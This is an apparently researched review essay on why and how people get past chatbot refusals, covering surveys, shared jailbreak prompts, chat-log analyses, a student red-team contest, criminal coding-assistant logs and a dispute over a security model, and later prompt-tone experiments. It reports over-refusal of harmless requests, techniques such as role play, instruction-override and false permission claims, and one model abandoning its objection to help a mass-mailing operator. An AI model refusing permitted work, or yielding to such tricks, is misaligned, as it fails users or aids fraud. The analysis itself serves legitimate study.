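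Mark Riedl's attempt to get a basketball forecast from ChatGPT shows how motives can mix. "It just didn't want to tell me," he told Metz in 2023. He wanted a forecast, but according to Metz the question could also have exposed bias in the model, which would interest Riedl as a researcher in human-centred AI. ChatGPT eventually picked Gonzaga, which did not win. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had picked Baylor University, which did not get past the second round. The refusal had no obvious protective purpose, and the forecast was about as useful as any other guess. One anecdote from an expert can't show how often this happens, but it fits both the exploration and information categories in the survey.

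Jenna Burrell, then director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that jailbreak prompts can give people a sense of control over a new technology. She compared their makers to the "phone phreaks" who, from the 1950s onwards, learned to manipulate telephone systems, partly to make free calls. Most of what she saw was playful, but she thought people could use the same methods in less playful ways.

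### Why people do not accept a refusal

Newer studies help explain the frustration behind some attempts, although none measured jailbreaking. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 exchanges with a chatbot. Some answers were correct and some were deliberately false, and in four of the five groups the chatbot also declined some questions. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were infrequent.

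The chatbot said it was unable to answer, and any reason it gave was about missing or conflicting information, not safety. The questions also came from a standard test set, so participants had less at stake than someone who needed an answer. Still, if people prefer a wrong answer to none, many will probably want to try again after a refusal.

How much people dislike a refusal does not seem to depend much on whether the request was innocent. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments of a chatbot's behavior, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Flat refusals scored far below full compliance, and refusals with an explanation scored only somewhat higher than flat ones.

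People who seek emotional support have more at stake. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for such support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal. In follow-up interviews, users described chatbots that mistook harmless remarks for risky ones. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Another chatbot told a woman who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer that it could not break curses for her, though she hadn't asked it to.

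After refusals from ChatGPT, she turned to Google's Gemini, which gave her at least some guidance. Switching chatbots adds no text to the prompt, so it is not a jailbreak even in the wide sense. The UK survey would probably have missed it. Other users came to accept the chatbot's response. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. The group was small and self-selected, and only six users took part in the interviews. Their accounts show that some refusals result from a misunderstanding, but benchmark tests give a better estimate of how often that happens.

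### Whether "jailbreaking" is the right word

Grosse and Ebert themselves doubt the word, and ask whether "exploring a new technology" would better describe most of the behavior, given the motives people reported. That phrase fits people who were curious or amused, but it leaves out that more than half of those who had tried, 120 of 231, wanted information that the chatbot had refused to give. They may have had good reasons for wanting it, and many were also exploring.

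"Jailbreaking" has the opposite fault, because it suggests an attack. A novelist who asks again for a bloody scene is not attacking anything.

Grosse and Ebert also give the main reply to their own doubt, which is that exploration can create risk whatever the motive. In their example, a workplace chatbot has access to customer or payroll data, and an employee who asks for a colleague's salary out of curiosity may get the same figure a thief would. They conclude that companies should put technical limits on what such a chatbot can reveal, and that these limits must withstand the many attempts ordinary employees will make.

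One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. He thought nobody should care if a private chatbot produces something rude that only the person who provoked it sees. He was more concerned about systems whose output reaches other people. He had explained an attack to someone who knew of a website that generated illustrated children's stories. That person tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of people having their heads cut off.

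In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. But it would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that broke its rules, and it might ban them. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some cases may need less strict constraints, perhaps in a mode labelled as experimental. That would suit people who want to see what a chatbot can do, but it would do less for the respondent who was "doing nothing wrong" and whose request the chatbot had misunderstood.

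## Records of real use: shared prompts, chat logs and incidents

Prompts and chat logs record what people typed, so unlike the surveys, they don't rely on people's memory. But researchers see only the ones that users posted, agreed to share or failed to hide.

### Prompts that people passed around

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made one of the first large collections of shared prompts for their paper *Do Anything Now*, named after the DAN prompt. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks. By linking jailbreaks with closely matching wording, they found 131 families of similar texts, which they called "communities".

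The jailbreak prompts were on average about one and a half times as long as the ordinary ones. Many gave the model a character to play, told it to disregard earlier instructions or claimed that it was running in an unrestricted mode, and some combined all three. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days.

The collection is now a historical record of the prompts enthusiasts shared in ChatGPT's first year. It favours elaborate prompts, because few people would bother to post a one-line explanation that happened to work. It also doesn't show how often people used the prompts.

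### Two million conversations sorted by toxicity

Chat logs should also contain the short, unremarkable attempts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets, totaling 2,224,629 conversations. Two collections of general chat, LMSYS and WildChat, supplied about a million each. The rest included conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share and two sets from events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where people tried to make models misbehave.

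There were too many conversations to read, so Creo and colleagues sorted them using automatic toxicity scores from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. If the user's text and the model's text both scored as toxic, they labelled the conversation a successful jailbreak. If only the user's text did, they labelled it an unsuccessful one. They labelled the rest "normal". About 5% of the conversations were labelled as jailbreaks, with 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful, so by these labels roughly one attempt in three worked.

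Creo and colleagues wanted to know whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than ordinary messages. They drew a sample of 103,981 conversations and applied 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, how far the text could be compressed and how well a small language model could predict it. Then they compared the groups using Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = \Pr(X > Y) - \Pr(X < Y)$$

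Here *X* and *Y* are the scores of messages chosen at random from the first and second groups. Delta is 1 if every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. They relied on delta because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a sample as large as theirs, which had more than 250,000 user messages.

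Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The other three were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, and the largest was for length, at 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. The successful jailbreaks also had a slightly less varied vocabulary and compressed slightly better. Both differences may be due to length alone, since longer messages in the data tended to score lower on these two measures. For comparison, the two DEF CON sets differed in length by 0.45.

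Creo and colleagues conclude from this that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and that it is wrong to describe an escalating arms race. How well the evidence supports this conclusion depends on the labels. The table shows what could fall under each combination of scores.

| User's text | Model's text | Label | Conversations that could fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak | A forbidden request that worked, or a gory scene that the model wrote without hesitation |
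| Toxic | Not toxic | Unsuccessful jailbreak | A refused request, or a user swearing at a chatbot that got a recipe wrong |
| Not toxic | Toxic | Normal | A polite request that drew an offensive answer |
| Not toxic | Not toxic | Normal | Ordinary chat, or a polite request that drew dangerous instructions |

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that results in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. The third row does not fit this definition, because the outcome is toxic but the label is "normal". The fourth row is a bigger problem, because toxicity scores detect insults, obscenity and threats, and directions for making a poison can contain none of these.

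If even 1% of the 2,114,400 "normal" conversations were really polite jailbreak attempts, that would add about 21,000 attempts, more than half the number labelled successful. The 5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how common jailbreaking was. It also cannot be compared directly with the quarter of weekly users in the UK survey who had tried to get past a refusal, since one person may have hundreds of conversations and try this in only one.

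The labels also affect the result on complexity. Rude but ordinary chat probably resembles other ordinary chat, so counting it as jailbreaks pulls delta towards zero. The rule also leaves out polite attempts, which are likely to include more of the carefully constructed ones. The finding is therefore reasonable for crudely worded requests, but it does not establish an upper limit on the complexity of all users' jailbreaks. The measures also capture only the complexity of the wording, so a clever way past a safeguard can score low if it is written as a short, plain sentence.

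Creo and colleagues also found that users' messages in WildChat stayed about as toxic over time, but the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217) and mostly stayed that way. They attribute the change to updates to the models behind ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the answers became less offensive, but weaker evidence that people had more trouble getting dangerous information.

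### A contest in Rome

Reading conversations by hand avoids the problem with toxicity scores, but the sample is much smaller. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues ran a contest in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva, a small Italian and English model built there. The students worked mainly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation with all the techniques it contained.

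When students used only one technique, they most often presented the request in an innocent-looking context, such as academic research. They did this in 51 conversations. It was also the only technique that appeared in at least one success on each of the contest's nine tasks. But most conversations combined several techniques, and in those the most common was role play, which gives the model a part to play. It appeared 331 times, compared with 240 for the innocent context.

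The contest also provides a rough baseline, because in 110 conversations the students simply asked for what they wanted. Of these, 7 (6.4%) succeeded, compared with 178 (14.2%) of the other 1,254. Added text seems to have roughly doubled the success rate, but the comparison does not adjust for how hard each task was. On one task, breaking an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, 48% of attempts succeeded.

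That task and another, in which the students had to extract a secret word, had nothing to do with safety. Rao and colleagues, who judge by the developer's intent, would count both as jailbreaks, but under a definition based on safety policy, neither would be. The students were also carrying out an assignment. Their choices show what technically trained people think of in two hours, which may differ from what a frustrated user or a criminal would think of.

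Giarrusso and colleagues also tested how easy jailbreak attempts are to recognise. They took 91 successful conversations, removed the model's answers, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether the user was trying to jailbreak the system. GPT-5 recognised 60 (65.9%) without the researchers' list of techniques and 71 (78.0%) with it. A rule based only on rude language would probably miss more, because it couldn't take account of meaning.

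### Logs that criminals left behind

In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described chat logs from people who had their own reasons for attacking a model. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor store users' prompts on the computers where they run, and Talos recovered records that users had left exposed. Some of these people were writing malicious software or running frauds. Others were looking for security flaws, and it was not always clear whether they had permission.

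Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. None of the tricks it found were sophisticated. People said they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split a task into parts that looked harmless separately, or used neutral words for what they were doing. One fraudster stored a blanket claim of permission in the assistant's saved memory, where it applied to every later session.

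In the clearest example, an operator with tens of millions of email addresses wanted to find out which ones still worked by sending each a notice about the recipient's "account". The model objected that the people on one list had not signed up for the service and that the message implied a relationship that might not exist. When the operator argued that the mailing was legal, the model partly conceded but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the site. Based on this one unverified claim, the model called the subject lines accurate and concluded that the ethical question "evaporates".

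It even suggested that the names of other businesses on the lists were just labels an internal team had chosen. The operator had not said this, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences from third parties.

This exchange is better evidence of a jailbreak than the many logs in which a model complied at once, because the model's objection shows how it responded before the user claimed to have permission. The models that complied at once might have done the same work without any mention of permission. Talos did not test this by sending the requests without that claim.

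Talos concluded that safeguards accomplished little when they did engage, but they had more effect in some of its own cases. One user got a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying it was for testing a home network. The model objected repeatedly as it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the tool. Another model refused to help probe an app for weaknesses, so the user switched to one without such restrictions. Switching models is not a jailbreak. Models also asked several self-described bug hunters for proof of authorisation, although repeating "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to get help.

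Some claims of permission were apparently true. One user had set up a project around a real bug bounty, with a list of the systems outsiders were allowed to test, and Talos judged the work legitimate. A criminal could have typed the same thing, but a model could in principle check this claim against the company's published rules, which it can't do when a user claims to be a nurse.

The sample consists only of people who left their logs where Talos could find them, and criminals who hid theirs may use more careful methods. It may also exaggerate how often models comply, since someone the model firmly refused would have had less reason to continue and would have left less to find. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits commercially if the threat looks serious. These are reasons not to treat "most of the time" as a measured rate, though they don't undermine the individual exchanges.

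### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The difficulty of telling defensive security work from an attack also led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

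Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable to identify flaws anyway. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, with concerns that the models could be jailbroken. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' earlier *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't provide any details of the threat.

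That evening the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to the models, even inside the United States. The letter did not order the company to withdraw the models from everyone. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for all customers.

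Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged a jailbreak more explicitly in a public post on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused.

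Anthropic had already replied, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a standard of withdrawing any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release.

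Anthropic had asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to read Amazon's report. She gave her account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which her own company, Luta Security, published. The researchers had taken code with known or planted flaws and asked Fable for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to export controls, since defenders need a model that can do such work.

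Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but not of what Amazon found, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the technical evidence in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their questions included whether the worrying ability was unique to these models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,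 another part of the Commerce Department. That answer identifies who was responsible for such assessments but not what they found about Fable.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned on 1 July.

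By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. The public statements do not show how much each affected the decision.

### What each side meant by "jailbreak"

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trains Fable to decline dangerous requests and also uses filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. The company had deliberately set these to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It believed that the technique used by Amazon's researchers had got an answer to a request within this margin.

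Anthropic uses "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and grades each one by what it obtains. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is very unlikely to be harmful, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 12 June the company called Amazon's finding a potential narrow jailbreak. By the end of the month it considered the finding minor, even though its new account disclosed that Fable had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first account had left out. Anthropic justified the low grade with its own tests, in which every other model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

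Sacks also used "jailbreak" narrowly, to mean getting past a safety limit, but he did not distinguish degrees of severity. He considered Mythos a cyberweapon and argued that a bypass that let someone operate it would almost have to be serious. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they fell below Mythos's level. The administration therefore judged the bypass by what the safeguards were meant to protect, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had obtained.

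The administration's approach has some merit, because a person who has found one gap may find a larger one, and the government heard about this gap two days after Fable's release. But the argument requires some evidence that the technique reached the abilities that set Mythos apart, or could be extended to reach them, and the public accounts conflict. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how researchers could access parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. If weaker models can do everything in the report, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by using Fable.

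Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak". "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote of asking for a repair and a test. Kahn's article quotes her but still calls it a jailbreak. She and Sacks disagree partly about what the original request was, and under Xu and colleagues' definition, that determines whether this was a jailbreak. If the original request was to find the flaws, asking for a repair was a disguise, and it worked because the model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it. If the request was to repair the code, there was no disguise, and Fable did what defenders want it to do.

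The case counts as a jailbreak in the wide sense, because the researchers got a refusal, changed the wording and then got an answer that served their purpose. But Creo and colleagues' rule would almost certainly have labelled it a normal conversation, since it is a polite exchange about software.

Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the specific technique, but it acknowledged that the new filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

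Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would score higher on how easy it is to find, especially after it appeared in a Fortune headline.

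## Experiments on harmless additions: simpler explanations and complete code

Much of the text people add to prompts to change a chatbot's answer has nothing to do with safety. They ask for simpler words or a complete program, and some promise the model a tip. Because the answers are harmless, researchers can publish their exact wording, and others can repeat the test.

### Simpler explanations

A chatbot's usual answer, pitched at an adult, is too hard for some people and too simple for others. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) watched 16 people, mostly from science and engineering, explore unfamiliar topics with a chatbot. Thirteen found the level of its answers inconsistent, and seven ended up adding text, in a follow-up message, that stated the level they wanted.

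To find out whether such a request works, researchers need a measure of difficulty. A common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two short answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The one for a high school student is "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules." It has 7 words and 11 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 11/7 − 15.59, or about 5.7. The one for a physics graduate is "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength." It has 11 words and 21 syllables, so its grade is about 11.2.

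The formula ranks the two answers in the right order, but it rates the graduate's answer as suitable for a 16-year-old. It also doesn't measure meaning. Changing "scatters" to "freezes" would make the first answer false without changing its grade of 5.7. Panigrahi and August cite earlier research that found the formula unreliable, and relied on three other measures: the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, the number of separate facts, and the length.

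Human readers are a better check. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for three levels of education (elementary school, high school and graduate school). People who did not know the intended level then judged which level each answer suited. Their judgments matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing, and they placed most of the answers at high school level. The researchers also collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and for these the judgments matched 79% of the time. The comparison favors the web explanations a little, because the simple ones came from a forum for simple explanations and the advanced ones from research papers, which made the levels easy to tell apart.

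That study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Panigrahi and August tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 98 scientific questions. They asked for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at adjusting jargon, which increased at all four steps for 46% of the questions. Random ordering would produce that result for about one question in 120, so the request clearly had an effect, but for most questions jargon did not increase at every step. From postdoctoral to senior researcher, it increased 55% of the time, little better than chance. The results were similar when the readers ranged from a child to an expert.

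Length was easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a longer answer at every step for 99% of the questions. But a longer answer can be easier to understand if the extra words explain something.

*The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions* (2025) describes a test in which the small model Llama 3.1 8B defined climate terms in one sentence each. The definitions had an average Flesch-Kincaid score of 19.9, a reading level well beyond an undergraduate degree. Asking for a definition that a 10-year-old could understand lowered the score a lot, but only to college level. The one-sentence limit may be part of the reason, since the model had to fit any explanation of hard ideas into that sentence, and the formula rates long sentences as harder to read.

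The request can also be worded more specifically. *Classroom AI* (2026) combined six school levels with nine limits on sentence length, from 4 to 20 words, to make 54 versions of the request for each question. The researchers then sorted the answers by their measured level rather than by the level requested.

It is less clear whether simpler explanations are less accurate. *RephQA* (2025), which tested 25 models on public health questions, found that the models often failed to follow instructions about reading level. Training made their answers easier to read but often less accurate, and some of the simpler texts left out key facts. Because this resulted from training, it does not show that adding a sentence to a prompt would reduce accuracy as much. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), a study of simplified biomedical abstracts, reviews earlier work and reports a persistent trade-off in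 which making text easier to read introduces factual errors, changes in meaning and omissions.

Users ask for some omissions. As they lowered the level, 13 of Panigrahi and August's 16 participants wanted less information as well as simpler words. But a patient who asks for a simple account of a medicine cannot see which facts were left out, and one of them could be a side effect.

### Complete code

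The complaint about incomplete code is mostly outdated. In late 2023 programmers began calling GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, "lazy" because it often replaced code they needed with a comment such as "implement method here" (Aider, 2024). In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version, which it said was meant to reduce "laziness" and would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly (quoted in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*).

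Aider is a tool that lets language models edit a program's files. In *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, its developer, Paul Gauthier, described a test he had built to provoke and measure the habit of replacing code with comments. In each of 89 large files from nine popular Python projects, the model had to move a block of code out of the larger structure that contained it and into a separate function. This is close to cutting and pasting, so a model has no good reason to shorten anything. A program then checked that the new function was about as big as the original block, to catch any such replacements.

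Gauthier compared two formats for the model's answer. In Aider's existing format, the model gave each passage to be replaced, followed by its replacement. The other was a unified diff, a standard format for file changes that marks each line to remove with a minus sign and each line to add with a plus sign. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo completed 20% of the tasks in the old format and 61% with unified diffs. The number of tasks with placeholder comments fell from 12 to 4. An older GPT-4 model improved from 26% to 59%, even though 28% of the files were too long for it to handle.

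These figures support a narrower claim than the headline. The model completed about 36 more tasks with unified diffs, but only 8 fewer tasks had placeholder comments, so most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as fewer edits that failed to apply. Gauthier thinks placeholders dropped because a diff is normally input for another program, so the model writes less like it is talking to a person. That is plausible, but he did not test it separately.

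He also tried the emotional appeals that users were sharing. In one prompt, he wrote that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. This prompt lowered the score in both formats. He tested the claims together, so the result does not show what a tip would do alone, but it does not support the belief that such appeals help.

OpenAI's January update did not solve the problem either, at least on this test. It did better than the November version in the old format but worse with unified diffs, and Gauthier judged it lazier overall.

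Other models soon had the opposite problem. By July 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was writing so much code that it hit its output limit and stopped partway through, according to Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024). The model's October 2024 version completed 92.1% of the 89 tasks on Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*.

For 2025 models, Aider published counts of placeholder comments on another set of 225 programming exercises. The count was zero for nearly every model, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest was 8, for a pair of smaller models working together. These exercises are an easier test than the 89 large files, and even GPT-4 Turbo had left placeholders in only two or three of an earlier set of 133 short exercises. The zeros therefore suggest that models leave placeholders less often than they used to, but don't prove that they have stopped.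 There seems to be no similar count for 2026 models. Some programmers now complain that coding agents take a different shortcut, copying and pasting code that they should reorganise.

### Courtesy, insults and threats

A request for a simpler explanation describes the answer the user wants. Other popular additions, such as "please", insults and threats, don't describe the answer, and people use them in the hope of getting a better one of the same kind. Researchers usually test these additions on multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, and compare the score with the score on the same questions without the addition.

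One early result attracted notice because it favored rudeness. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones. It got 80.8% right when they were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a gap of two questions. In February 2026 they ran a 50-question test ten times, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points, with 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. A longer paper with the same main title (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They added flattery, and threats such as destroying the model if it answered wrongly. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten runs.

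| Model | Flattery | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

No tone was best for every model. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score but lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's by 11 points. ChatGPT-5-nano had scored above 99% in every tone on the 50 easier questions, but scores that high left almost no room for differences, so they were weak evidence that tone didn't affect it.

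The small differences are weaker evidence than their statistical significance suggests. The threat's 1.3-point advantage on Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to about seven or eight questions out of 570. Dobariya and Kumar found it statistically significant across ten runs of the same questions, so the difference recurs on those questions but might not appear on a new set. Scores also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o scored between 88.1% and 89.3% across ten runs of 570 questions with the same flattering tone.

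Another paper, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The very rude prompts scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in 5. The differences were small, and politeness did not always help. On philosophy questions, GPT scored about 3 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, but it also scored about 2 points lower with very polite ones. Tone may also slightly affect output length. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts drew about 14 more tokens of output on average, which added less than two hundredths of a cent to the cost.

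An average near zero can hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each model every question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". They counted the questions each model got right all 100 times, at least 90 times and at least 51 times. Only one of these six comparisons showed a significant difference. At the lowest threshold, GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please".

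On individual questions, though, the wording sometimes mattered a lot. GPT-4o's success rate on one question was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other wording. Together, those two questions change the average over all 198 by about a hundredth of a point. Meincke and colleagues picked out the most extreme cases, so some of the smaller differences on their list could be due to chance, but gaps of 60 points in 100 attempts are too big to be. The researchers could not explain why a wording suited a particular question, so a user can't know in advance which to choose.

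A plain formatting instruction had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed a line telling the model how to lay out its answer, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. Removing the line did not significantly change how many questions the models got right more than half the time, so it seems to have made their answers more consistent without giving them new knowledge.

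### Promises of payment

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested tips more recently and on a larger scale than Aider did. It used eight tasks that economists give people to measure effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each of 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did each task 20 times. The models got 68.6% right when promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, 68.1% when told there was no payment, and 68.5% when the prompt didn't mention money.

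Most differences for a single model on a single task were within 10 points, which is two answers out of 20, and they followed no pattern. There is therefore little sign that a strong effect on some models cancelled out an opposite effect on others. A few of the published p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The statistical tables therefore contain mistakes, but the averages support the conclusion without them.

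Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model always exerts its maximum effort and that mentioning pay does not change how it computes an answer. This explanation goes further than their data, and threats considerably lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score in Dobariya and Kumar's test. It is safer to conclude only that this promise made no difference on these tasks.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. Prefixes meant to motivate the models, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the ratings. But the quality of the work, as graded by another model, improved for only some combinations of model and prefix, so a higher rating is poor evidence that the work will be better.

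Discouragement had a more uniform effect, as prefixes that described the task as futile or meaningless led to worse work from all five models. One of these prefixes included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less.

### Expert roles

Many prompting guides recommend telling the model that it is an expert in the subject of the question. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of question and how researchers score the answers.

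Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers out of 5 on six qualities. The average was 4.390 with no role and 4.382 with a role chosen to suit the question. The role raised depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.923 but lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550. Answers given with a role were longer, with more caveats and technical terms. They scored slightly higher than answers without one when the user wanted advice, and lower when the user wanted a concept explained. No human readers took part, and the grading model may have given higher expertise scores partly because the answers sounded more expert.

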